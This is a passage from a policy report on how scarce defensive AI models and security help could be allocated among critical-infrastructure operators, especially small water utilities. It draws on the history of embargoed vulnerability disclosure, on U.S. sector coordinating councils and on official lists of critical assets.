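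The 100 enquiries received in three months already outnumber the utilities that volunteers reached in nearly two years. Money will probably limit the scheme before demand does. The first funds came from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Braun wants to reach tens of thousands of utilities, which he says will eventually require federal funding. Congress already funds NRWA's work with rural water systems, so it could enlarge an existing contract instead of creating a new agency. Until then, a utility that waits too long for free help can complain only to the people providing it.

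### Why a login may not help

When Mythos appeared, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* suggested that it could bring huge security advances to poorly funded sectors such as water. That could happen if water equipment vendors use it. Giving each utility its own access is much less likely to achieve this, because the most urgent problems at many utilities are not hidden flaws in code.

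In 2024, researchers looked for industrial control systems exposed to the internet. According to Dewhirst, more than half of the devices they linked to water and wastewater would accept commands without checking who sent them. No one needs a frontier model to find that flaw or to know the remedy, which is to take the device off the open internet or require a proper sign-in.

Disconnecting a pump controller from the internet still takes work. Someone has to discover that the controller is online and find out who connected it, perhaps a contractor who left no records. The operator may use the connection to check the tank level from home at night, so the utility needs a safe replacement before anyone removes it. Then someone has to make the change and check on site that the pumps still start. A model can explain each of these steps well, but at a utility with one operator, the only person available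 to carry them out is already busy with other work, such as reading meters.

Braun described a utility with two employees, one of whom also had to run the town's Fourth of July parade. "We can send them alerts all day," he said, but there was nobody to act on them. Better flaw-finding would produce more alerts for that utility. Tisdale says some rural utilities also lack the broadband to run modern security tools or receive patches.

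Vendors with strong models won't fix every weakness either. Corman, who runs a project to protect water supplies, points out that industrial products often contain open-source code, and that nobody has a good record of which products contain which code. A volunteer maintainer could fix a flaw in a shared library, but a utility's pump controller could still run the old version for years.

AI can still be useful to these utilities. An ordinary public model could help the superintendent in Wilder draft an emergency plan or understand a confusing sign-in setting, and she would not need anyone's approval to use it. Stronger models might do more good at the companies that monitor small utilities. If a model filtered out false alarms, one analyst could monitor more networks, and each utility would hear only about problems that needed a visit.

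### Who should get the first visit

Visits would remain scarce even with generous funding. Tisdale wants Congress to pay for cybersecurity "circuit riders", advisers who travel from one rural utility to the next. About 45,500 community systems serve fewer than 10,000 people. With 200 advisers, each would cover about 228 utilities and could spend roughly one working day a year on each, so the programme's managers would have to decide which utilities to prioritise.

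Franklin's monitoring scheme mostly helps utilities that ask for it or that its organisers and the security companies recruit. The companies already sell to water utilities and have a financial reason to find more customers, so they may look first for utilities that could pay later. Braun is also interested in the utilities that supply cooling water to AI data centres. Those utilities may well be targets, but the data centres, their largest customers, can afford to pay for protection, so charitable money would do more elsewhere.

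Corman's project, UnDisruptable27, has a more useful rule, which is to look first for services whose loss would contribute to deaths or panic within 24 to 48 hours. It settled on water because energy and healthcare were better prepared and a disruption to food supplies would take longer to do harm. It then chose to work with hospitals and the water utilities that supply them. By May 2026 the project was midway through its pilot, so it has not yet shown how much safer those utilities are.

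A utility can easily tell whether it meets that test, and an allocator can apply it without collecting a list of security weaknesses. The test would put a small town with a regional hospital ahead of a larger suburb without one. A town an hour from the nearest hospital would rank low however weak its defences were, so a programme using the test should reserve some visits for such towns.

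## Response teams and embargoed flaws: who was told first

A small water utility is often among the last to hear of a flaw in its own equipment. A few companies hear early so they can prepare a fix, and the utility learns of both the flaw and the fix on the day of publication. Response teams have rationed this early knowledge since the 1980s by choosing which companies to tell first, so they are the closest precedent for rationing defensive AI.

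The oldest team is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The Pentagon's research agency set it up in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. People who find a flaw can report it to CERT/CC, which identifies and contacts the vendors whose products contain it. Its usual policy is to publish the flaw after 45 days, whether or not every vendor has a fix.

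### How an embargo works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free encryption library. Ten companies build the library into remote-access gateways, the boxes that let a utility's staff sign in to the control room from home.

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the library's maintainers or to a response team.
2. The coordinator chooses whom to tell. All ten gateway makers need to act, but the coordinator may know of only seven, since few vendors publish what their products contain.
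3. The chosen parties write and test their fixes, and agree on a date.
4. On that date they publish the flaw and release the fixes together. The utility can now protect itself, and attackers can start work too.

If someone leaks the flaw during the third step, attackers learn about it while the utility has no fix to install. The coordinator then usually publishes the flaw immediately, along with any fixes that exist.

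Each extra party told about a flaw adds a fix but may also leak the flaw. If every party had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten parties and 63% with a hundred. Nobody knows the true figure, but this risk is why coordinators seldom tell operators. A utility that knows about an unfixed flaw can usually do little except disconnect the gateway.

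### 2008: competing vendors release one fix

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine. A DNS server that sent a query would accept a reply if it carried the right identifying number, one of 65,536. Kaminsky found a way to make the server send query after query, so an attacker could keep guessing until a forged reply matched. The attacker could then send a bank's customers to a fake site.

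Because the weakness was in the design of DNS, most vendors' software had it. Sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to agree on a remedy, and CERT/CC helped bring in other vendors. The remedy made each server vary the port, or numbered channel, it used for each query, so a forger had to guess among billions of combinations. This was a known general defence, and it gave attackers few clues to Kaminsky's method.

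Microsoft, Cisco and others released their fixes on 8 July. Kaminsky asked researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw until he explained it at a conference in August, but the details stayed secret for only 13 days after the release. Another researcher guessed the method, a security firm that knew the details published them by mistake, and attack tools followed within days. About half of the servers that people tested through Kaminsky's website were still vulnerable.

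The choice of whom to tell was easy to defend because the test was whether a company made DNS software. Competitors kept the flaw secret for over three months while they wrote the fix. The plan also included a month for internet providers and other operators to install it, which they needed, but that part failed.

### 2014: Google tells some companies about Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could send a short message but claim it was long, and the server would fill the gap in its reply with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory. That memory could include passwords or encryption keys.

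A Google researcher had found the flaw by 21 March 2014. Google fixed its own servers before it told OpenSSL's maintainers on 1 April. Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many other websites, also fixed their systems before the flaw was made public. Amazon's cloud service, Yahoo and Cisco got no advance notice, and the US government said it learned of the flaw when the public did.

The case for telling Cloudflare and Akamai early was that a repair at either one protected many sites. The same reasoning would have favoured Amazon. No published rule distinguished Amazon from the other two, and personal contacts probably mattered more than any measure of public harm.

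The embargo ended early because Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the same flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national response team. OpenSSL's maintainers had planned to publish on 9 April, but they judged a leak more likely now that a second team knew of the flaw, and published on 7 April. The two teams had found a two-year-old flaw within about two weeks of each other. Such coincidences should become common when many organisations scan the same libraries with similar AI models, which makes a long embargo harder to justify.

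The delay in repairs harmed some operators. An attacker used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. The security firm TrustedSec, citing an unnamed source, said that thieves also used it to get into Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain that lost data on 4.5 million patients. They reportedly got in through a network device from Juniper, another company that had no early notice. An earlier warning to Juniper might have helped, though the hospital chain would still have had to install the fix.

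### 2018: Intel and the processor flaws

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in how processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next. A malicious program could use traces left by those guesses to read data belonging to another program, or perhaps to another customer on the same cloud server. Google's researchers told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on 1 June 2017. The companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

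After seven months of secrecy, they had to publish on 3 January instead. Linux developers had been making large, hurried changes in public, outsiders had started to guess why, and a news site had reported a serious processor flaw.

Members of the House of Representatives asked the companies whom they had told about the flaws. Intel replied in February that it had not told US-CERT, then the federal response team, before the news broke because it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited them. Google said it had left that decision to the chip makers. American officials therefore learned from the press about the flaws, which affected most of the government's computers.

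More importantly for operators, Intel also said it had not analysed the risk to critical infrastructure because it did not expect the flaws to affect industrial control systems. Makers of industrial equipment soon published lists of affected products, and Microsoft's emergency fix disrupted some of Rockwell Automation's factory software. A power company could have told Intel that control rooms run on ordinary processors and that operators would need time to test the fix.

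*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Lenovo and Alibaba, both Chinese companies, had received advance notice of the flaws. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2018, Arm's representative said the company had also notified customers in China so that they could work on fixes. Senator Bill Nelson thought it highly likely that the Chinese government had therefore known about the flaws before the US government. Nobody produced evidence that the Chinese government had used them. Telling Lenovo was sensible because it had to update its computers, but that doesn't explain why Intel left out US-CERT.

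CERT/CC had no part in the preparations either. On 3 January it first advised replacing the affected processors, which almost no operator could do, but it soon advised installing the updates instead. CISA was in much the same position with Mythos in April 2026.

One argument for telling a government late is that its intelligence agencies may exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it, but Intel did not give that as its reason.

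### 2001: early warnings for a fee

Personal contacts and business relationships did much to decide who was told first. An earlier scheme used paid membership. In April 2001, CERT/CC and the Electronic Industries Alliance, a trade association, founded the Internet Security Alliance. Press reports put its annual fees at $2,500 to $70,000, depending on company size. Members who agreed to keep the information confidential could learn of flaws before CERT/CC published them, potentially weeks ahead under its 45-day policy.

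Critics objected that taxpayers already funded CERT/CC, so a company that could not afford to join would help pay for warnings to its richer competitors. The organisers answered that CERT/CC's public advisories would remain free and come out as before.

This answer is incomplete. Even if the advisories arrived on the same day as before, non-members would face a greater risk of a leak, because more people would know about the unfixed flaws. The fees also gave CERT/CC an incentive to keep flaws secret for longer, since that would make membership more valuable. An AI developer that sold early access to findings, instead of giving it to whoever could fix the most, would have the same conflict of interest.

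### The linux-distros list publishes its rules

Linux comes in many versions, called distributions, whose publishers include companies such as Red Hat and volunteer projects such as Debian. They share so much code that one flaw often affects them all. Openwall, an open-source security project, hosts a private mailing list called linux-distros, where their security staff can learn of such flaws before the public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules, including nine criteria for joining. Among other things, a distribution must:

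- have users outside its own organisation;
- have a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw's publication;
- show why it needs early notice if it only repackages another distribution;
- take part in the public security community and agree to share the list's work;
- find someone already on the list, or a long-standing outside participant, to vouch for its representative.

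The 10-day rule is unusually good because, unlike Anthropic's 100-million-person estimate, it measures how much difference early access would make. A publisher that takes months to fix a flaw gains little from a week's notice. Applications are also public, so a rejected distribution can read the discussion and compare itself with successful applicants. Openwall (2017) invited comments on the criteria before processing a group of applications.

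Members of the list can keep a flaw secret for at most 14 days, and preferably less than seven. Afterwards, the person who reported it must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it too. This limits how long a publisher outside the list can be at a disadvantage.

Members of the list may use what they learn about a flaw only to prepare fixes for their users. In rare, extreme cases, they may also use it to protect the systems on which those users' security most depends. They may not warn their own customers early, give them an undocumented fix or even hint at the flaw in public. A cloud company on the list therefore can't use its membership to benefit the rest of its business.

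If a member leaks something, it must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak. The rules include no procedure for expelling that member. The criteria require members to have a record of fixes that continues to the present and to contribute after joining, so a member that stopped qualifying could presumably lose its place. But they don't specify who would decide that or whether the member could appeal. The designers of a scheme for distributing powerful AI models would need to settle both questions in advance.

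Volunteers have to enforce all of this. In April 2014 the list's host admitted Amazon's Linux distribution to the list and, on the same day, sent three messages asking members to clarify dates and stay within the limit, then 14 to 19 days. He wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that he had never volunteered to be the only "policeman". By 2017 the list had a set of named tasks for members, such as vetting applicants and publishing the average length of embargoes, because, according to Openwall (2017), most of these tasks had been "everyone's and no one's responsibility".

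The list normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is visible, but Linux kernel developers often publish fixes before distributions have released them. One option discussed on the oss-sec mailing list in 2022 was to allow the flaw to be kept secret anyway, although attackers could infer it from the code changes while most users waited for the fix. The current rules allow a narrow exception for some kernel flaws and for less serious flaws in curl. AI models that can read thousands of code changes a day make such exceptions riskier.

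A water utility could not join the linux-distros list, because it does not maintain a distribution with users to protect. It also would not need to join if its suppliers were members and it installed their fixes promptly. The list is a fair way to choose among suppliers, but not a way to decide which operators need help installing fixes.

### December 2026: a secret about encryption

AI developers have published some of their cryptographic discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so no operator needed advance warning.

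On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more serious flaws. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

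By then other organisations knew at least part of the secret. After private briefings, eight technology companies, including Apple, Cloudflare and Microsoft, had urged everyone on 2 December to adopt the new standards, according to Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*. British officials confirmed that the discovery existed. None of the eight is a power company, water utility, hospital or bank, although some of these operators may have had undisclosed briefings.

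Choosing suppliers makes sense here, as it did in 2008, because operators mostly get their encryption from browsers, cloud services and equipment makers. But in 2008 the vendors had a fix ready to release when they announced the flaw. In December 2026 the replacement mathematics already existed but still had to be installed in an enormous number of devices. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, with their highly skilled engineers, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems.

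### What operators could learn in the first week

NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk and critical systems. The Bank of England told lenders to move as soon as possible (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast*, 2026). British and Australian cyber agencies also called for faster adoption (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

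Operators had to work out from scattered clues which older cryptographic methods were in danger. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, and Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected the main clues. Most secure web connections rely on two families of methods, RSA and elliptic curves. P-256 and P-384 are specific elliptic curves.

| Who | Basis for the remark | What they thought operators should assume |
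|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive | A private briefing | Anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves is affected |
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library | Inference from the NSA's guidance | 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker; RSA and P-384 might serve for a while |
| Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer | A source he considered reliable | P-256 is "broken" in the cryptographer's sense, which may not mean that an attack is practical |

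The differences affect what an operator should do. Suppose a water utility's gateway uses P-256 to check that a software update comes from the vendor. If Valsorda is right, the vendor might be able to switch to P-384 with a modest update and replace the device later. Under Prince's advice, the utility should plan to replace the method altogether, and perhaps the gateway too. Neither the utility's part-time contractor nor most vendors can tell who is right.

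Waiting also has risks. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A utility that orders a pump controller this month may keep it for 15 years, so before it signs the contract, it needs to know whether the controller can be secured later.

After Prince posted his hints, bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by as much as 14%, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). The market was already falling, so his posts were not the only cause. Under the linux-distros rules, a member would have needed the reporter's approval to post such hints. Whatever conditions applied to the December briefings allowed Cloudflare's chief executive to tell the public more than NIST did.

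The most detailed official instructions are in NSA guidance, which tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that this guidance is aimed mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors. Civilian operators have to wait for NIST, which has promised a new, faster timetable for retiring older standards. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA also promised more contact with leading companies in communications, finance, energy, healthcare and "other critical sectors". The statement does not name water, and few small utilities would count as leading companies.

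Officials could help all of these operators by naming the affected algorithms while keeping the attack methods secret. The objection that hostile researchers would then know where to look was strong on 1 December. It is much weaker now that respected cryptographers have publicly pointed to the same curves, and attackers can follow those clues more easily than a hospital can.

The embargo also has no published end date. Keeping the weaknesses secret until everyone has upgraded would take years, and other AI developers may find them long before then. Anthropic and OpenAI found them independently, much as Google and Codenomicon both found Heartbleed.

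An end date matters more when the NSA is involved, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that operators have not yet fixed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering requiring that it see any significant findings first. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert who wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government, told Reuters that foreign developers would do the research themselves.

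Intel's silence in 2018 is a good reason to give the government early notice, but the notice need not go to the NSA alone. NIST and CISA could receive each finding on the same day as the NSA, with a deadline for telling operators which methods to replace. The NSA could still argue for a delay, but it would have to persuade two agencies whose job is to help civilians defend themselves.

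## Sector coordinating councils: industry's seat in government planning

Response teams mostly work with software companies. American infrastructure operators have a separate route to federal officials through sector coordinating councils, industry bodies that each represent one sector in government planning. No council has rationed defensive AI, but an official who wanted to know which water utilities should get help first would probably ask the water council. In 2026 the government changed who decides that council's membership.

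The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and nine federal departments and agencies act as their sector risk management agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists, for example, the Treasury for financial services and the Department of Health and Human Services for healthcare. Each sector has two councils. Operators and their trade associations sit on the sector coordinating council, while federal, state, local and tribal bodies sit on the government council. An official from the sector's agency and one from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) co-chair the government council.

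Companies set up the coordinating councils themselves, and until 2026 each council chose its own members. Chief executives lead the electricity council, which also coordinates the industry's response to storms and attacks, according to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *ESCC Brochure*. Other councils rely more on trade associations, which speak for operators such as a town waterworks whose one operator can't travel to Washington. An archived federal page, *critical infrastructure sector partnerships*, described the councils as representing operators "both large and small". This claim is hard to check because nobody has comprehensive figures on who takes part.

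### Advice in closed meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires federal officials to announce meetings, open them to the public and share the papers when they regularly seek joint advice from the same group of outsiders. In March 2006 DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from that law. CIPAC was mainly a legal framework for the existing councils. Industry and government members used it when they met to agree on a recommendation. They didn't need it for a simple briefing, according to CISA (2024).

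There is a good reason to close some of these meetings. If three power companies told the Energy Department that a certain message made a common relay fail, an attacker in the audience would learn how to cause a blackout. The companies would therefore probably not mention the flaw at a public meeting, and the department would not find out about it.

But the same companies might also advise the department to give them ten years to replace the relay, and no customer would be there to object. From 2014 registered lobbyists could attend on behalf of members. A participant seeking a related federal contract had to tell the official in charge, but the councils handled most other conflicts of interest themselves. DHS assumed that a council had dealt with any conflicts unless the council reported a problem.

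The public had some ways to follow CIPAC's work. DHS normally posted a brief agenda for each meeting and sent an official to check that the participants followed the rules. It also made the membership rosters public, as DHS's *Notice of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2021) shows. Anyone could request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, although officials could withhold sensitive parts. These checks showed who had met and roughly what they had discussed, but not necessarily what they had recommended. Secrecy makes sense for the faulty relay, but much less for a recommendation about which kinds of operator should get help first, because a council could publish that without describing any weakness.

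CIPAC's ethics rules would have limited what a council could say about rationing. Participants had to avoid any action that gave a company preferential treatment, or appeared to. The water council could probably have recommended that utilities supplying hospitals go first. If it had named 40 utilities, some of them its own members, the list would have been hard to reconcile with that rule. Any recommendation would have been non-binding, because only federal officials could decide whether to act on it.

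### Sixteen months without a legal framework

DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025, along with other advisory bodies, in an effort to streamline its operations, according to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025). The coordinating councils could continue because they were private bodies, but they had lost the legal basis for confidential talks. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, reports that the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government. Representatives of several industries told Cybersecurity Dive that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with officials.

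The gap lasted until July 2026, so when Mythos appeared in April, operators had no exempt forum in which to agree on advice to the government about who should get it. They could still lobby officials, as the makers of operational technology did.

The replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which DHS established on 1 July. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the official notice, which again exempts the councils from the open-meetings law. The main change is who selects the members.

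| | CIPAC, 2006 to 2025 | ANCHOR-CI, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses industry's members | Each coordinating council | CISA's director approves members and can add others; sector agencies can recommend them |
| Kinds of council | Sector and cross-sector | Sector, cross-sector, regional, and councils for industries that span several sectors |
| Small operators | No fixed places | Members must vary in size and location |
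| Rules on conflicts of interest | In the charter | Not in the founding notice; expected in later bylaws |
| Duration | Renewed from time to time | Two years, renewable |

CISA could use its new power to give small operators more representation. If the health council consisted of large hospital chains, the director could add a rural hospital without asking the chains. FDD also notes that the government can now assemble a group quickly, without waiting for an industry to reach consensus. That speed would be useful if a developer offered engineers for the next three months.

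The director could also leave out a company that had criticised the administration. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that membership should not depend on an agency's or administration's favour. FDD wants CISA to publish its eligibility rules and explain its decisions. Both steps would help protect an operator that wanted a seat, and CISA could take them without revealing anything about the operator's defences.

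It's less clear whether companies will speak as freely as before. FDD says that ANCHOR-CI preserves the old legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) also says these protections are missing. Part of the disagreement may be about what CIPAC protected. CISA's guide to CIPAC explains the open-meetings exemption at length but mentions no immunity from lawsuits. Even so, companies will probably say less if their lawyers think they have lost a protection.

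Besides working through the councils, CISA had by November picked about 100 vital companies for direct talks about security, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026).

### Little evidence of results

Auditors have had trouble establishing what these partnerships achieve. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, told Congress in 2014 that DHS did not systematically record why companies accepted or refused its security surveys. Nor did it record whether they made improvements afterwards, the Congressional Research Service reports. DHS could therefore survey a plant without learning whether it became safer.

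In 2023 GAO examined how the sector risk management agencies were carrying out duties Congress had set in a recent defence law. Agency officials told the auditors that they had little or no money set aside for this work and struggled to see their sectors' security problems because companies took part voluntarily. Only the EPA had procedures to track whether its efforts were effective.

The councils vary in strength. A 2013 study found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong communities working on infrastructure protection through these partnerships. The strongest had active trade associations and faced specific threats to individual companies. In 2022 an industry committee that advised CISA also warned of uneven capability between sectors. A developer that asked every council where to send engineers would probably get useful advice from some and very little from others. If it followed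 only the useful advice, its engineers would go to the best-organised sectors.

The councils and their government counterparts helped write a risk management plan for each sector, including a profile of the organisations in it. Nearly a decade later, CISA used these profiles to help decide which companies its proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents should cover. An allocator could use updated profiles to check that its list had not missed a whole class of operator. If Anthropic had compared its first partner list with such profiles, it might have noticed sooner that the list included no makers of industrial controllers.

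Independent experts had a much smaller role under CIPAC. A security researcher who belonged to neither council could attend by invitation and explain a flaw, but could not help draft the joint advice or lead a working group. For example, an expert on pump controllers could tell the water council that a certain model was easy to attack, but would have no say in whether utilities using it should get help first. The expert could write to the agency separately, though that carries less weight than a sector's agreed position. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* says the new system creates more openings for outside experts, but leaves unclear how many CISA will invite.

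### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

In February 2026 nine large operators, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Southern Company, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure without waiting for the government. It grew out of an older working group of banks, telecommunications firms and energy companies. Utility Dive reports that the founders worried about federal cutbacks and how little the sectors planned together.

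The Alliance's first task is to identify the services that several sectors depend on. It also wants a plan for overlapping emergencies, such as a natural disaster and a cyberattack in the same region. An allocator could use this work, like the Energy Department's modelling of the grid, to identify small operators that many others depend on.

By late September the Alliance had nearly 50 members in six sectors: communications, energy, financial services, information technology, transport and water. Healthcare was not among them. The Alliance's announcement (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026) lists 16 chief executives from financial services, including the heads of all eight banks that founded FSARC. Seven of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners are also represented: Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia. An AI developer that asked the Alliance whom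 to help would therefore often be asking companies it had already chosen to help.

The Alliance openly selects its members. Its leaders want operators with the resources to contribute to its projects, which is reasonable for a group that has to do the work itself but rules out most small utilities. They say they will consult small operators and share what they learn with operators of all sizes. The Alliance also aims to make open-source code safer, which could help a town waterworks outside the Alliance if its vendors install the corrected code. Another aim is to promote AI models among organisations that already have suitable security safeguards, which might exclude a hospital with one overworked computer technician.

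The Alliance can reasonably speak for large companies that depend on one another, but it has no mandate to speak for the hospitals or small utilities outside it. It also has less legal protection than the federal councils. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Utility Dive that such groups lack government intelligence and immunity from competition law. The Alliance has also begun to give general advice, telling chief executives in November to prioritise their assets and test their response and recovery plans (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). That advice is sensible, but a company's ranking of its own assets doesn't show whether they matter more than the local hospital's.

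The regional pilots that the Alliance is considering could correct the imbalance. They could include water plants, health clinics and military bases. If a pilot tested how to restore services across a town, the waterworks could explain which repairs it needed before the bank's data centre could reopen. The waterworks would need help to take part, such as someone to cover its operator's shift.

### A seat for AI companies

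In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed making AI a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The sector would cover organisations whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems, and their data centres and specialised chips (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Supporters argue that many essential services already depend on a few models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once.

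This is a good argument for protecting AI developers. If a thousand hospitals used one company's model to detect intrusions, an attack that shut the model down could leave them all with weaker defences on the same day. Designation would also give developers access to federal services, often free, such as threat intelligence and help during an attack. But CISA is short of staff, and OpenAI can afford its own analysts much more easily than a rural hospital can.

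An AI coordinating council would presumably represent the companies that supply defensive AI, since the proposed definition covers them and not the operators that use their products. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expects the government to eventually treat frontier models as critical infrastructure, but possibly within an existing sector. The information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers. Hayden also predicts that agencies will fight over who would lead.

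A new AI council could still be useful if it met regularly with the councils for water, power and health. Operators could tell developers which equipment they cannot patch, or that they need engineers more than credits, and developers could warn operators that a more capable model was coming. But if the AI council also advised officials on which operators should get restricted models, its members would be helping to choose their own customers in private.

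## Official lists of critical operators in the United States and Europe

An allocator could use a government's list of critical operators instead of asking an industry council which ones matter most. American officials have drawn up several such lists, most of them secret and fairly short. The European Union's published rules sort a much larger number of organisations into two categories.

The first large American list, the National Asset Database kept by DHS, was long but not useful. The Congressional Research Service reports that it grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 as states sent in nominations. It included nuclear power plants and dams, but also petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations individually.

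### A classified list that few officials used

DHS started the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program in 2006 to list critical assets, and a 2007 law requires the department to keep such a list. States nominate assets such as bridges and power plants, and CISA decides which to accept based on the deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and damage to national security that losing each one would cause. An asset reaches Level 1, the higher of two levels, if it passes a threshold on at least two of these measures. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) compares the loss of a Level 1 asset to Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of 11 September 2001. The lists are classified, and DHS does not publish the thresholds.

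In May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them at Level 1. Many states had stopped contributing. Ten sent nominations or updates in fiscal year 2017, six in 2018, 11 in 2019, one in 2020 (when DHS didn't ask for any) and 14 in 2021. Half of the 50 states sent nothing in any of the five years.

Few of the people the list was meant to guide were using it either. Three of the 12 CISA regional advisers GAO interviewed said they used it to a limited degree when planning visits. None of the four sector risk management agency officials used it regularly, and only one of six state agencies did. One adviser, who had two weeks to check dozens of assets, called the estimates of harm "a total guess". CISA's headquarters replied that advisers only had to confirm that the assets were still operating under similar conditions. If so, the people who know the sites best don't check the figures that decide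 the ranking.

The programme also assessed one asset, or one connected group of assets, at a time. Water officials told GAO that the list was no use to them before a major hurricane in 2017 because it could include a hospital but leave out its water system, even though the hospital would have to evacuate without water. CISA officials said that the failure of one large transformer may fall below the thresholds, but an attacker who exploited the same weakness in many transformers at once could cause a regional or national emergency. Defensive AI mostly finds such shared weaknesses. If 300 small utilities run the same faulty controller, none would appear on the list, whereas Anthropic's 100-million-person measure would at least have counted everyone who depends on the controller's code.

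States also had a financial reason to nominate assets, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency counts listed assets when it calculates state security grants. The count makes up about 10% of one grant formula, and CISA officials said that states often nominated borderline assets as a result. From fiscal year 2018 to May 2021, states nominated 421 assets, and the list grew by 38. If a place on the list brought free engineers, it would be worth far more to a state than a small share of a formula, so an allocator should expect many more doubtful nominations.

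CISA does make good use of the list when a hurricane approaches, searching it for assets in the storm's path and asking regional staff to watch them. The same search would not work for an attack on widely used software, which does not follow a geographic path.

DHS accepted GAO's recommendations. It promised to update the thresholds in fiscal year 2023 and to contact the states that had sent nothing for three years. CISA's leaders have since focused more of their public effort on other ranking methods.

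### Companies that learn in confidence that they are critical

Section 9 of Executive Order 13636, from February 2013, told DHS to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause a regional or national catastrophe. DHS confidentially notifies the owners and gives its reasons, and an owner can ask it to reconsider. This process gives owners more than Anthropic offered in April 2026. But DHS does not notify companies it leaves off the list, so they have no notice to contest.

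The order barred DHS from listing commercial information technology products, so the list could include a power company but not the commercial software in its control room. This is almost the reverse of Project Glasswing's first choices.

The White House order required DHS to speed up security clearances for staff at infrastructure companies, starting with the companies identified under section 9. Clearances let staff see classified warnings. Officials can process only so many at once, so the order is a modest precedent for using an official list to decide who gets something scarce first.

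Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, doesn't think the designations worked well. In CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), he says officials would in effect congratulate a company on being a "Section 9 entity" without telling it which of its functions made it critical. He contrasts a bank's bulk payment system with its branch two blocks away. The same criticism applies to a list of AI recipients, because even if the bank belongs at the top of the list, using a model for a month on the branch's appointment software would protect very little.

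### A replacement list, years in the making

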